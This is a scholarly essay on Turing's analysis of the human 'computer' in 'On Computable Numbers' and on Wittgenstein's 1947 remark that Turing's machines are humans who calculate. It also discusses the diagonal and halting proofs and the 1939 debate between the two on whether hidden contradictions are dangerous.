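By section 9, Turing has defined his machines and proved that there are problems that none of them can solve. He still has to show that his definition of "computable" covers every number that people would naturally call computable. He admits that any argument for this must in the end appeal to intuition. He therefore asks what processes a person can carry out in computing a number.

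A person computes by writing symbols on paper, which we can suppose is ruled in squares "like a child's arithmetic book". Children write one number under another, but they could calculate without doing this, so Turing gives his person a single row of squares, the tape.

Next Turing limits what the person can take in. The number of different symbols must be finite, because among infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart reliably. This restriction is not serious, since people can string symbols together, as they do when they write 17. But long strings are hard to recognise at a glance, as when someone tries to see whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. So there is also a limit to how many squares the person can observe at once, and they have to look again to see more.

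Turing treats states of mind in the same way. Only finitely many "need be taken into account", because if there were infinitely many, some would be so close together that the person would confuse them. The person can always avoid a complicated state of mind by writing more on the paper.

Turing then divides the work into steps so small that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In each step, the person either changes a symbol in a square he is observing or shifts his attention to squares within a fixed distance. Either change may come with a change in his state of mind. The distance is fixed so that a long search does not count as one step. Turing imagines a mathematical paper so long that it refers back to Theorem 157767733443477. To be sure which theorem was meant, a reader would have to compare the numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking them off in pencil.

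The person's state of mind and the symbols he observes determine what he does next and what his next state of mind will be. So Turing can describe a machine that does this person's work. The machine has one state for each of the person's states of mind, and it scans the squares that the person would observe.

Suppose a clerk has to add 478 and 356. At school he learnt to write one number under the other and work from right to left. To fit the sum on a single row, he writes the two figures of each column side by side and leaves a blank square after them for the answer, so the row begins as 4, 3, blank, 7, 5, blank, 8, 6, blank. He observes three squares at a time and only has to remember whether he is carrying one.

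| State of mind | Squares observed | What the clerk does | Next state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| carrying nothing | 8, 6, blank | writes 4 in the blank | carrying one |
| carrying one | 8, 6, 4 | moves three squares left | carrying one |
| carrying one | 7, 5, blank | writes 3 in the blank | carrying one |
| carrying one | 7, 5, 3 | moves three squares left | carrying one |
| carrying one | 4, 3, blank | writes 8 in the blank | carrying nothing |
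| carrying nothing | 4, 3, 8 | moves three squares left | carrying nothing |
| carrying nothing | three blanks | stops | |

Every third square now holds a figure of the answer, 834. A column can contain a hundred different pairs of figures, and the clerk has two states of mind, so he needs two hundred rules for what to write and a few more for moving along and stopping. With these rules and enough paper, he can add two numbers of any length if he puts zeros in front of the shorter one. A machine with two states and the same rules would write the same figures in the same squares.

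Turing's standard machine scans only one square at a time, but it can do the sum too if it has more states. When it scans an 8, it enters a state used only for that symbol, and this state affects what it does when it reaches the 6. Turing says a machine can "effectively remember" symbols in this way.

The phrase helps Dresner explain a remark near the beginning of Turing's paper, where he says that human memory is necessarily limited and that this justifies his definitions. The remark is puzzling because people now usually think of the tape, which has no limit, as the machine's memory. Dresner answers that in 1936 the tape corresponds to the clerk's paper, and that Turing locates memory in the changes of state, of which there are finitely many. The clerk remembers the carried one in the sense that it affects the next figure he writes, so Turing doesn't have to suppose that the clerk has a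 small "1" written in his head.

Turing also gives a version of the argument that avoids the term "state of mind", for anyone who finds it too vague. The clerk can stop at any point, go away and forget the sum, so long as he leaves a note explaining how to continue. Turing imagines a clerk so "desultory" that he never does more than one step at a sitting. After writing the 4, for example, he might leave a note saying "Carrying one, now move three squares left". The note replaces his state of mind, and a colleague who knew the rules could continue from it as well as he could.

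### Why Turing needed the clerk

Wilfried Sieg, a philosopher who has written extensively on the history of computability, thinks Wittgenstein's sentence is exactly right. In a comment Lupacchini quotes, he says it "captures the very feature" of Turing's analysis that makes the analysis "epistemologically relevant". Robin Gandy, a logician who had been Turing's student, made a similar point about Turing's paper, writing that its analysis "makes no reference whatsoever to calculating machines" and that Turing machines appear only as the result of the analysis.

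Shagrir, in *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines*, explains why Turing had to start from a human being who calculates. The *Entscheidungsproblem* was the problem of finding a method that people could follow to decide whether a formula is provable. Logicians would not have accepted a supermachine as a solution if no human being could follow its process, even in principle. To show that no such method exists, Turing therefore had to cover everything that a person could do by following instructions.

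Turing's proof shows only that no machine of his kind can answer certain questions, which would be a minor result if people could answer them by some other routine. He recognizes this in section 8, where he writes that we may treat "there is a general process" as equivalent to "there is a machine" if and only if we can justify his definition of "computable". Section 9 is meant to justify it.

Alonzo Church had reached the same answer to the *Entscheidungsproblem* with a different definition. But according to Shagrir, Church assumed, without giving a reason, that his definition covers each step in a formal calculation. Turing did give a reason, which was that the steps have to be simple if people with limited eyesight and memory are to carry them out.

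Sieg has restated Turing's restrictions as three conditions. Determinacy means that what the person can recognise at once settles the next step. Boundedness sets a fixed limit on how many arrangements of symbols he can recognise at once and on how many states matter. Locality means that he changes only what he can recognise at once and moves his attention only a limited distance. A Turing machine can compute any function that a person can compute under these conditions. Gandy thought that for human calculators Turing's argument amounted to a proof.

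Wittgenstein described Turing's machines as humans who calculate. Church's review of Turing's paper makes a similar comparison in the other direction, saying that a human calculator with pencil, paper and explicit instructions "can be regarded as a kind of a Turing machine". Church wanted to assure mathematicians that a definition in terms of machines covers what people can do. Wittgenstein's description draws attention to the people whose work the definition describes.

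Both versions have some truth in them. Turing argued that a machine can match anybody who calculates by rote. The converse is easier to show, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a human being can work through any Turing machine's program without ingenuity or insight. Turing's first example of a machine has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, leaving a gap after each figure. We can read its table either as a description of a device, which in one state prints 0 and moves right, or as a list of orders telling a clerk to print 0, move right and look up the next line.

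But Turing's human computer is an idealized clerk. Shagrir notes that it never makes a mistake and has as much time and paper as the job requires. In this it resembles the gear wheels in Wittgenstein's machine-as-symbol, which never bend.

Sieg explains why Wittgenstein's sentence is true, but not why Wittgenstein thought it worth writing down. When Wittgenstein discussed the paper with Turing and Watson in 1937, none of them would have needed reminding that a computer was a person. The reminder was more useful by 1947, because Turing had begun to design an electronic computer and the meaning of "computer" was changing. Shagrir finds that textbooks now explain the Church-Turing thesis in terms of what machines can do and seldom mention clerks.

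Dresner thinks that Turing's own views also changed. In 1936, he argues, Turing regarded computing as something people do in public with symbols on paper, not as a process in the mind or the body, but he no longer held this view after the mid-1940s. If Dresner is right, Wittgenstein may have been defending Turing's 1936 view against the one he held in 1947. However, there is little sign that Wittgenstein followed Turing's later work, and in 1950 he had not read Turing's article in *Mind*.

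### A slide from mathematics to the mind?

Shanker reads the sentence as a criticism, both in *Wittgenstein versus Turing on the nature of Church's thesis* (1987) and in the opening chapter of *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI*. He thinks Turing conflated two separate matters. In the first two sections of the 1936 paper, Turing gives a mathematical design for a device that transforms coded instructions and data. In section 9, he defends the claim that we may compare a man who is computing to such a device. Shanker regards this claim as philosophy and thinks it misrepresents the mathematics.

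Shanker finds a clue in Turing's first description of the machine, in which Turing calls it "so to speak, 'directly aware'" of the symbol it scans. The design does not require the machine to be aware of anything. On Shanker's reading, Turing defines human calculation in mechanical terms in section 9, and this seems to entitle him to describe a machine in words meant for people.

Shanker notes that Wittgenstein's sentence looks like the opposite of this complaint. He asks why Wittgenstein did not say that Turing's humans are really machines, and finds the answer in the wartime remarks about the accidental machine. If nothing calculates unless its results can be correct or incorrect by a standard, then in Turing's argument only the clerk calculates, and the machine represents what he does.

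Some of Turing's wording supports Shanker. Turing calls the clerk and his tape a "physical system", and says that the observed symbols and the state of mind determine the operation. "Determine" can refer to a cause, as when the temperature determines whether a pond freezes. It can also refer to a rule, as when the rules of addition determine that a clerk adding 8 and 6 should write 4 in the units column. Turing's proof works in either sense, because it only requires that there be one next step. But a reader who thinks of causes may believe that Turing has explained what happens inside a person who adds.

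The version with the note suggests the other sense, because the clerk could read in the note what to do next and still write the wrong figure. So the slide that Shanker describes is tempting, but Turing doesn't clearly make it in his paper.

Shanker's division of the paper is harder to defend. He treats section 9 as a philosophical addition that the mathematics doesn't need. Without that section, however, we have only a theorem about what one kind of machine can't do, and the *Entscheidungsproblem* remains open. Proudfoot and Copeland also reply to Shanker that the 1936 thesis does not imply mechanism about the mind and that there is no reason to think Turing was confused about this.

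The wording of the 1947 entry is not much like an objection either. When Shanker repeats the sentence, he writes that Turing's machines "are really humans who calculate", but he added "really". Wittgenstein's German has *ja*, which here means something like "after all" and usually marks something the listener already knows. Wittgenstein does put "machines" in quotation marks, which may suggest distance from the word. But he then says that one could also express what Turing says in the form of games, which would be strange if he thought that what Turing said was confused. In the next entry, he works out his own proof in Turing's style.

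### Calculating as a language-game

Floyd takes the sentence as a reminder of where the machines came from, not as an attack. The mention of games is important to her because she thinks Turing's model is itself a language-game in Wittgenstein's sense. Wittgenstein imagined builders with a language of four words so that we could see everything the words did. Turing likewise left out almost everything about a person doing mathematics except the paper, the symbols and the next instruction.

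Floyd (2023), in *“Surveyability” in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing*, supports this with the requirement that the clerk recognise each symbol at a glance. Hardly anyone can tell a row of ten strokes from a row of eleven without counting. People can judge the number of objects at a glance only up to about four, which is one reason they invented numerals. If clerks could not be sure which symbol they were looking at, they would argue endlessly over whether they had followed their instructions.

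Floyd connects Turing's demand for recognisable symbols with Wittgenstein's remark that mathematicians do not in general quarrel over the result of a calculation, which he calls an important fact. In *On Certainty*, notes from the end of his life, Wittgenstein says that he might do a multiplication twice to make sure, or have someone else check it, but he asks whether doing it twenty times, or having twenty people check it, would really make the result more certain. If people never stopped checking, they would not be doing what we call calculating. Floyd therefore sees Turing's demand as close to a grammatical remark about calculation, and only secondarily as a psychological one.

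Turing mixes empirical claims with conceptual ones. He says it is "in accordance with experience" that we can't take in very long symbols at a glance, and creatures with sharper eyes might take in longer ones. But his argument requires only that there be some limit. It is hard to see how anyone could follow written instructions without being able to tell the symbols apart, and we don't seem to have learnt this from experiments.

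Floyd also thinks that the most likely source of Turing's idea is the *Brown Book*, in which Wittgenstein describes people who obey orders by looking up signs in a table, and considers a "general training" in using any such table. The dates fit, since Turing worked out his machines in 1935 and 1936, soon after Wittgenstein dictated these notes.

But her own research suggests another source. Turing attended Max Newman's Cambridge course on logic in 1935. In the previous year's lectures, Newman had said that the study of formal proofs requires "the possibility of recognizing symbols, and of scanning rows of symbols". The idea came from the German mathematician David Hilbert, who had posed the *Entscheidungsproblem*. Turing's tape is very like a row of symbols that somebody scans.

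The American logician Emil Post published an almost equivalent account in 1936 without knowing of Turing's. Post described a human "problem solver or worker" instead of a machine, so evidently a logician could start from a person following instructions without Wittgenstein's help. Post came to believe that the results revealed limits of the human mind, a conclusion that Floyd says Turing did not share.

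Lupacchini also reads the sentence as common ground, and she considers it alongside the proof in the next entry. She thinks the two entries contain the core of Turing's argument and show that Wittgenstein fully grasped its significance. The proof is the stronger evidence, since he could hardly have produced a variant of Turing's reasoning without understanding it.

Wittgenstein offers the builders' language as something to compare with ours, without claiming that all language works like it. Turing's clerk, however, has to represent everyone who will ever calculate by any routine, because a single exception would invalidate the proof. When Wittgenstein looked for the essence of reading, he found only a family of cases, so he might have doubted that one description could fit all calculating, but he expresses no such doubt in the 1947 entry.

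A defender of Floyd can answer that Turing analysed only one way of calculating. People also calculate by estimating, by spotting shortcuts and by moving beads on an abacus without thinking of rules. Turing had to show only that his clerk could reach any result people can reach by rote, not that everyone calculates as the clerk does.

### The human calculating machine

Wittgenstein had twice before described a human being where readers might expect a machine. In Part IV of the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, which he also wrote during the war, he says that if calculating looks to us like the action of a machine, "the human being" doing the calculation is the machine. The calculation would then be something like a diagram that part of the machine draws.

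The sentence begins with "if", so Wittgenstein isn't claiming that people are machines. He is correcting a mistake about what the machine would be. When a clerk adds 478 and 356, the clerk is the only thing in the office that moves, so only he could be compared to a mechanism, and the figures on his paper are what he produces. Because 834 follows so inexorably, one may mistakenly feel that the numbers themselves produce the answer and that the clerk only reads it off.

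The other remark, in Part V, is about the man trained to check proofs in a system such as Bertrand Russell's, who may otherwise be an imbecile. Wittgenstein calls him a "human calculating machine".

Wittgenstein thought that someone could check Russell's proofs without understanding anything. Turing relied on a similar idea in section 9 of "On Computable Numbers", where he says that one can construct a machine to find all the provable formulas of Hilbert's logic. So Wittgenstein accepted an important part of what Turing needed, namely that the steps of a formal proof require training but no insight.

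People have worked in this way. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony produced huge tables of logarithms for the French government by dividing the work among dozens of people, most of whom only had to add and subtract. Turing came close to Wittgenstein's phrase in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, where he wrote that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who is subject to strict discipline "is in effect a universal machine".

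In a passage that Lupacchini quotes from the same report, Turing adds that other people and the senses constantly interfere with a man. He comes close to a machine without interference only when he is "concentrating" and trying to shut out these distractions. For Turing, then, calculating like a machine takes effort and discipline, and a person can do it for a while and then stop.

These passages count against the idea that Wittgenstein thought it absurd to call a calculating person a machine. But they don't support mechanism about the mind, because to describe a human being who is nothing but a calculating machine, Wittgenstein had to take away the rest of that person's intelligence. A clerk who adds up a bill normally also knows what a bill is, and would be surprised if three cups of tea came to 834 pounds. Shanker could fairly say that Turing's description omits this wider understanding,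 though Turing did so on purpose.

### Gödel's objection

The logician Kurt Gödel criticised Turing for a different reason. He accused Turing of the "philosophical error" of holding that human mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones. But he greatly admired the 1936 analysis. In 1931 Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic leaves some questions undecided, and *Wittgenstein, Turing and Gödel* records that he thought only Turing's "precise and unquestionably adequate" definition of a formal system allowed a rigorous proof of his theorems in full generality.

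In a passage that Lupacchini quotes, Gödel writes that Turing completely disregards the fact that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing". He argues that we understand abstract terms more precisely as we use them, and that we come to understand new ones. At each stage a mathematician may have only finitely many distinguishable states of mind, but their number could grow without limit as he works. Gödel's example is set theory, in which mathematicians have proposed ever stronger axioms about infinite sets. He admitted that nobody understood this process well enough to turn it into a definite procedure.

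To see whether this damages Turing's 1936 argument, suppose the clerk is halfway through a long addition when he has an idea that lets him skip the remaining columns. He may well get the right answer, but he is no longer following the instructions he started with, and Turing was asking what people can do by following such instructions. Gödel's developing mathematician, however valuable his work, isn't following such instructions either.

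Turing's wording also shows that he did not make the claim Gödel attributes to him. He says that finitely many states of mind "need be taken into account", not that a mind has only finitely many. Later in section 9, he leaves open the possibility that Gödel accuses him of ignoring. He considers a sequence that no machine can print. Each machine has a number, and the nth figure of the sequence is 1 if machine number n goes on printing figures for ever, and 0 if not. Turing writes that, as far as anyone then knew, people might be able to calculate any given number of these figures, but not by a uniform process. Once they had calculated enough figures, they would need "an essentially new method" to obtain more.

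Gödel has a better case against one of Turing's reasons. Turing says that if there were infinitely many states of mind, some would be so close that the clerk would confuse them. If our concepts become sharper with use, we might learn to distinguish states that we used to confuse. But this criticism doesn't affect the version with the notes, because Turing sets no limit there on the number of possible notes. He assumes instead that fixed rules determine the next step and the next note from the current note and the symbols on the tape. To escape the argument, a mathematician would have to write notes that no fixed rules could produce, and then nobody could have given him a complete set of instructions at the start.

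Lupacchini defends Turing in much the same way, pointing out that he examined the limits of a person who is computing. She also suggests that Turing designed the universal machine to cope with the kind of difficulty Gödel raised. This suggestion is less convincing, because a universal machine can do only what some other machine with a fixed table can do, and Gödel argued that mathematicians may not be bound to any fixed table.

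Gödel and Wittgenstein, as Shanker reads him, disagree with Turing about different things. Gödel accepted Turing's description of mechanical calculation but thought that mathematicians could do more. On Shanker's reading, Wittgenstein would object even to saying that the machine adds 478 and 356. Gödel's objection applies more strongly to a 1947 lecture in which, as Proudfoot and Copeland report, Turing described the human brain as a digital computing machine. A claim about the whole brain has to cover mathematicians inventing methods as well as following them.

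## The rule that says "Do what you are doing"

After the remark about humans who calculate, Wittgenstein writes in his entry of 30 July 1947 that games could express what Turing says. The interesting ones, he writes, would have rules that lead a player to "nonsensical instructions". His example is the "racing game", presumably a board game in which players race their pieces round a track. A player may get the order "Go on in the same way" when it makes no sense, for instance because he is going round in a circle. Wittgenstein adds that the order makes sense only in certain positions.

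Suppose square 7 on the track has the instruction "Follow the instruction on square 12". If square 12 reads "Go back three squares", a player who lands on square 7 goes back three squares. But if square 12 also reads "Follow the instruction on square 12", he has nothing to do. He understands every word and hasn't broken any rule, and the same words could be a good instruction on square 7.

### A list of digit rules

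In the next entry Wittgenstein uses an instruction like this in a proof he calls a variant of Cantor's diagonal proof. The mathematician Georg Cantor showed in 1891 that no list, even an endless one, contains every endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Wittgenstein's variant is about rules for writing digits. Here is the beginning of a list of such rules, with the digits they produce.

| Rule | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
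|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Always write 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Always write 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Write 1 at odd places and 0 at even places | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. At place *n*, do what rule *n* does at place *n* | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? |

Rule 4 is the diagonal rule. To follow it at the first place, we look up what rule 1 gives for that place, which is 0, and write it. At the second place we look up rule 2 and write 1, and at the third we look up rule 3 and write 1. At the fourth place we have to look up rule 4, and we learn only that we should write whatever we write.

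Wittgenstein supposes that the diagonal rule is the hundredth on the list. The rule then requires only that the hundredth digit equal itself, so "for n = 100 it is not a rule". The rule of the game is "Do the same as...", and in this special case it becomes "Do the same as you are doing". If every rule on the list determines every digit, the diagonal rule can't be on the list.

Cantor swaps 0 and 1 along the table's diagonal, so his sequence begins 1, 0, 0. It differs from the first sequence on the list at the first place, from the second at the second place, and so on, so it can't be on the list. If we tried to put a rule for it at number 4, we would have to write at the fourth place the opposite of what we write there. Neither 0 nor 1 would satisfy that rule, whereas either would satisfy Wittgenstein's.

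Cantor's result is therefore stronger than Wittgenstein's. We can repair Wittgenstein's rule by adding "but at place 4 write 1", and then it can stay at number 4. The repaired rule might produce the same digits as another rule further down the list. Wittgenstein has shown only that the diagonal rule as it stands doesn't belong on the list, but Cantor's sequence is missing from the list however we describe it.

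### The machine that reaches its own number

In section 8 of *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing also uses a diagonal that he leaves unchanged. He begins with a plausible but mistaken argument. Each of his machines has a finite table of instructions, so we can number the machines and, it seems, list the endless sequences they print. We then change the diagonal by subtracting each digit from 1. If machine number K printed the changed sequence, its Kth digit would equal 1 minus itself. Twice this digit would then be 1, so 1 would be even. We might conclude that nobody can list these sequences.

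Turing answers that it is a mistake to assume a machine could print the changed sequence. To do so, it would have to work out which machines belong on the list, and some don't because they print only finitely many digits. He calls these machines circular, and calls machines that print infinitely many digits circle-free. Turing wanted machines that would work out endless decimals, so he counts a machine that goes on printing forever as a success.

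Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the word "circular" is misleading, because a circular machine need not be stuck in a loop. They describe a program that searches for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and prints a digit for each pair it finds. The program is circle-free if there are infinitely many pairs. Otherwise it is circular, even though it keeps searching larger numbers and never repeats itself.

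Turing supposes that there is a machine D that can determine from any machine's number whether that machine is circle-free. He uses D to construct another machine, H, which works as follows.

1. H takes the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn, and uses D to test each one.
2. If the number doesn't belong to a circle-free machine, H goes on to the next number.
3. If it does, and this is the *R*th circle-free machine H has found, H works out the first *R* digits that this machine prints. It writes down the *R*th of them as the next digit of its own sequence, and goes on to the next number.

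H therefore prints the unchanged diagonal of a table of all the circle-free machines. D always produces an answer, and a circle-free machine always prints its *R*th digit, so H finishes each number and goes on to the next. This means H is circle-free.

But H has a number of its own, K, and eventually reaches it. D can't correctly give the verdict "circular", because H is circle-free. If D gives the verdict "circle-free", H has to compute the first *R* digits of its own sequence. It can compute the digits before the *R*th. But to find the *R*th, it has to compute the first *R* digits that H prints and write down the *R*th, which is the task it has already begun. It never finds this digit, so it is circular. Since D can't correctly give either verdict, D cannot exist.

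Turing knew that he could have used the changed diagonal here too. He called that proof the "simplest and most direct" and thought it perfectly sound, but he worried that it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". He preferred a proof that gave some insight into what it means to be circle-free.

### The halting problem

Most people who have heard of Turing's proof know a different one, about the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will stop when given a certain input. Suppose a program could always determine this. We could then use it to write another program, *q*, which takes any program *p* and checks whether *p* would stop if given its own text as input. If *p* would stop, *q* runs for ever; otherwise, *q* stops. If we give *q* its own text, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so no program can solve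 the halting problem.

Rahul Ilango, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sums up Turing's strategy in Nautilus' *Alan Turing and the Power of Negative Thinking* as asking what someone is doing and then replying, "No, I'm going to do something different". This describes *q* well, but H is meant to do exactly what each machine on its list does. Livingston's *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the ‘Finitude’ of Language* also retells the 1936 proof as a proof about halting. Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" does not occur in Turing's paper. They trace the halting proof to a 1952 textbook by the American logician Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. But even they change the digits on the diagonal when they sketch Turing's proof about circle-free machines.

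Turing does come close to the halting problem in his next step, where he shows that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. Suppose a machine could. For any machine M, Turing describes a series of copies, the first of which prints another mark in place of M's first 0, the second in place of M's first two 0s, and so on. A further machine, G, tests M and then each copy, and prints 0 whenever it finds one that never prints 0. We then test whether G ever prints 0. If it never does, M prints 0 infinitely often. Doing the same with 1 would let us determine whether M is circle-free. But Turing has already shown that no machine can determine this for every M.

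He needs this second result to settle the *Entscheidungsproblem*. For each machine, he writes a formula that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints 0. If there were a general test for provability, we could use it to find out which machines ever print 0. The second result rules that out, so there is no such test.

### A new proof or a deflation?

Floyd calls H the "Do-what-you-do" machine. She stresses that Turing, unlike those who use the halting proof, doesn't build negation into the machine's instructions, and she thinks Wittgenstein was one of the few to notice this. In her view, the 1947 entry contains a distinct and valid form of proof that concerns rules rather than the sequences they produce, and that depends on no particular formal system or diagram. The reader needs only an everyday idea of following a rule to see that nobody can follow a certain rule, because it is a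 tautology, meaning that it holds whatever one does. He doesn't have to find a contradiction.

Wittgenstein's argument is valid. If every rule on the list determines all its digits, and the diagonal rule would fail to determine one of its own if it were on the list, then the diagonal rule isn't on the list. Floyd is also right that this argument differs from Cantor's, though it proves less.

She goes too far when she says that avoiding negation makes Turing's proof more general, so that it also applies in, for example, intuitionistic logic, where one may not assume that every statement is either true or false. Logicians who accept only this logic still accept Cantor's argument and the halting proof. They allow refuting an assumption by deriving a contradiction from it, and anyone can change a 0 to a 1.

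H also resembles the contrary program *q* more than its instructions suggest, because it makes D's verdict on it wrong either way. If the verdict is "circular", H skips its own number and goes on printing for ever, so it is circle-free. If the verdict is "circle-free", H gets stuck at its own number and never prints another digit. Turing needs both cases because he has to rule out both verdicts, whereas Wittgenstein can stop at the empty instruction because he has no D to refute.

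A reader could also take Wittgenstein's version to deflate Turing's result. On this reading, Turing has only written down words that fail to give an instruction at one point, though he seems to have found something machines cannot do. Wittgenstein's comment that the diagonal rule "is not a rule" for the hundredth digit supports this reading. It may rid a reader of the idea that a self-referring machine must be mysterious.

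It doesn't affect the theorem, however. "Do the same as you are doing" is obviously empty, but it isn't obvious that no machine could sort the circle-free machines from the circular ones. The request to build such a machine is clear enough, and engineers might have spent years on it. Wittgenstein doesn't say that the empty instruction is all there is to Turing's proof, but if he thought so, he had overlooked D.

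In this entry, Wittgenstein gives the central idea of only the first of Turing's three steps. He doesn't ask whether a machine could draw up the list of rules, and he leaves out the problem about printing 0 and the translation into logical formulas. So Lupacchini is too generous in reading the entry as a sketch of why the *Entscheidungsproblem* has no solution.

Still, he chose the right idea, the unchanged diagonal, which is the distinctive feature of section 8. He could have got a changed diagonal from Cantor or almost any book on logic, so either he had read that section with some care or someone had explained it to him well. He may have been remembering the conversations of 1937, since he wrote Watson's name in brackets at the end of the remark on games. Watson's 1938 article on the foundations of mathematics describes Turing's machine as getting stuck. The entry is good evidence that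 Wittgenstein understood how this proof depends on an empty instruction, but it doesn't show how much of the rest of the paper he had followed.

### "A contradiction jams"

In *Zettel*, shortly before the diagonal argument, Wittgenstein asks why people should fear a contradiction more than a tautology. "Write what you are writing" and "Write the opposite of what you are writing" are equally useless as orders, because anything would obey the first and nothing would obey the second. But logicians usually regard a contradiction as far more dangerous, and Wittgenstein and Turing had argued in the 1939 lectures about whether they are right.

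According to Lupacchini, Wittgenstein considered the saying that "a contradiction jams and a tautology does nothing", and asked how this could explain anything. Suppose someone orders a man to open the window and not to open it. Nothing physically stops the man from acting. He might stand still, open the window halfway or ask whether this is a joke, but nobody would count any of these as obeying the order. Turing thought that the most natural reaction to such an order was "to be dissatisfied with anything which is done". Wittgenstein agreed that we naturally compare a contradiction to something that jams.

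They disagreed about contradictions that nobody has noticed yet. Both had in mind the system in which the German logician Gottlob Frege had tried to derive arithmetic from logic. Frege published the first volume in 1893. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that his axioms allowed a class of all the classes that are not members of themselves. Such a class is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. The published system had therefore contained a contradiction for nine years before anyone noticed.

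Wittgenstein denied that such a contradiction was like a germ that shows "general illness". He imagined someone who explains how the chess pieces move without mentioning the edge of the board, so that one player takes the rules to allow jumping off the board and another doesn't. He asked whether a contradiction had been hidden in the rules all along. Turing remarked that the teacher wouldn't jump off the board but the pupil might. When Wittgenstein asked what harm this would do, Turing said the real harm comes with an application, when a bridge may fall down.

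Wittgenstein replied that if a bridge falls down, the engineers have used a wrong law of nature or made a mistake in calculating. He couldn't see how an undiscovered contradiction could affect their work, and he thought they could avoid it once someone had found it. Turing thought that if there were contradictions in a calculus, something was almost certain to go wrong somewhere. Wittgenstein answered that nothing had gone wrong that way yet.

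### Getting round the rule

Wittgenstein accepted that one might derive a contradiction in Frege's system and then use it to derive anything. He advised, "just don't draw any conclusions from a contradiction". Turing said this wouldn't be enough, because one could get round the rule and reach any conclusion "without going through the contradiction".

A short argument shows one way to do this. Suppose an engineer's calculus lets him derive both that a cable is steel and that it isn't.

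1. The cable is steel.
2. So either the cable is steel or the bridge will carry a thousand tonnes.
3. The cable is not steel.
4. So the bridge will carry a thousand tonnes.

People take each of these kinds of step every day. The engineer never writes "The cable is steel and it is not steel", so a ban on drawing conclusions from statements of that form would not have stopped him.

Wittgenstein could extend the ban to forbid using a statement and its denial in the same argument, but this would not block a paradox that the American logician Haskell Curry published in 1942. The paradox is easiest to explain with the sentence "If this sentence is true, the bridge will carry a thousand tonnes."

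1. Suppose that the sentence is true. Then what it says holds, namely that if it is true, the bridge will carry a thousand tonnes.
2. We have supposed that it is true, so the bridge will carry a thousand tonnes.
3. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, the bridge will carry a thousand tonnes. This is just what the sentence says, so it is true.
4. So the bridge will carry a thousand tonnes.

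This argument never uses the word "not". Frege's system has no sentences that refer to themselves like this, but one can construct a class in it that serves the same purpose. Turing gave no such example in his reply, but Curry showed three years later that Turing was right.

Logicians have since designed systems, called paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction doesn't allow one to infer everything. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski published an early one in 1948. Many of these systems reject the last step of the argument about the cable. If "The cable is steel" could be both true and false, lines 1, 2 and 3 would all be true, but line 4 might be false. Giving up this kind of step is a serious loss, because people rely on it all the time, for instance when they conclude that the keys must be in the bag because they are not in the coat. Curry's argument still works without this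 step, so anyone who wants to keep a principle like Frege's has to weaken the rules for "if" as well.

These logics support part of each man's position. Wittgenstein predicted in 1930 that mathematicians would one day study calculi containing contradictions, and they now do. He was also right that a contradiction need not undermine a whole system. But Turing was right that it isn't enough to decide not to draw conclusions from contradictions. Logicians had to rewrite the ordinary rules of inference to keep a contradiction from affecting the rest of the system.

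### Would the bridge fall?

The history of mathematics supports Wittgenstein better on the question of bridges. Early users of the differential calculus worked with infinitely small quantities. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley objected that they treated such a quantity as nonzero when they divided by it and as zero when they dropped it from the result. Mathematicians took more than a century to provide consistent foundations, and meanwhile scientists and engineers used the calculus with great success. They knew from training and experience when to drop the small quantities, and they didn't look for the absurd results the rules might have allowed.

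Wittgenstein relied on this kind of good sense. In the lectures he imagined someone who derives a contradiction from the liar paradox, in which a man says "I am lying", and then concludes from the contradiction that 2 × 2 = 369. Wittgenstein said we should not call this multiplication.

The trouble is that wrong answers do not always look as silly as 369. Suppose that an engineer's rule book says that one may cancel any factor that appears on both sides of an equation. These rules are inconsistent with the rest of arithmetic, because 1 × 0 = 2 × 0, and cancelling the 0s gives 1 = 2. The engineer has never noticed this. He is working out a load in tonnes, and arrives at this equation, in which *s* is the distance in metres between two supports:

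(*s* − 3) × load = (*s* − 3) × 10

He cancels *s* − 3 and concludes that the load is 10 tonnes. But if the supports are exactly 3 metres apart, the equation reduces to 0 = 0, which is true whatever the load is, so the real load may be 20 tonnes. His working contains no contradiction, and the answer looks sensible.

The engineer followed every rule in his book, although Wittgenstein would have called this a mistake in calculation. We call it a mistake because our own books have a rule against dividing by zero, and mathematicians have this rule because they know what happens without it. So a hidden inconsistency can do harm before anyone discovers it, as Turing feared. But the repair is as small as Wittgenstein expected. The engineer only has to add one exception to the rule for cancelling, and he can keep most of his earlier results.

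### Who takes the steps?

If a system's axioms are contradictory, the usual rules let us derive every statement it can express, but we have derived a statement only once we have taken the steps. People who used Frege's system to prove ordinary truths of arithmetic went on getting ordinary truths, because they had no reason to take the steps that lead to Russell's class. Turing's fear is easy to exaggerate if we think of a calculus as a machine that runs by itself, because we may then imagine that every statement has already been derived and that every sum anyone does in the calculus is therefore unreliable. Floyd thinks Wittgenstein was warning against this picture of logic as a "super-machine".

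Wittgenstein said that the point of avoiding a contradiction was to avoid "that place from which you can go in every direction". Such a place is a problem for someone who wants to know where to go next, like the player on square 12. Lupacchini also records that when Wittgenstein suggested that people can always reinterpret rules, Turing said that this doesn't seriously come up in practice, a remark Wittgenstein thought very important. In practice people agree about how to go on, and they usually stop when a result makes no sense.

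Turing later came close to this view. In a 1954 article for general readers, which Floyd quotes, he wrote that results such as his own went some way towards showing "the inadequacy of 'reason' unsupported by common sense". In 1939 he had wanted more assurance than common sense could give that a calculus was safe to use, though he had not been against common sense.

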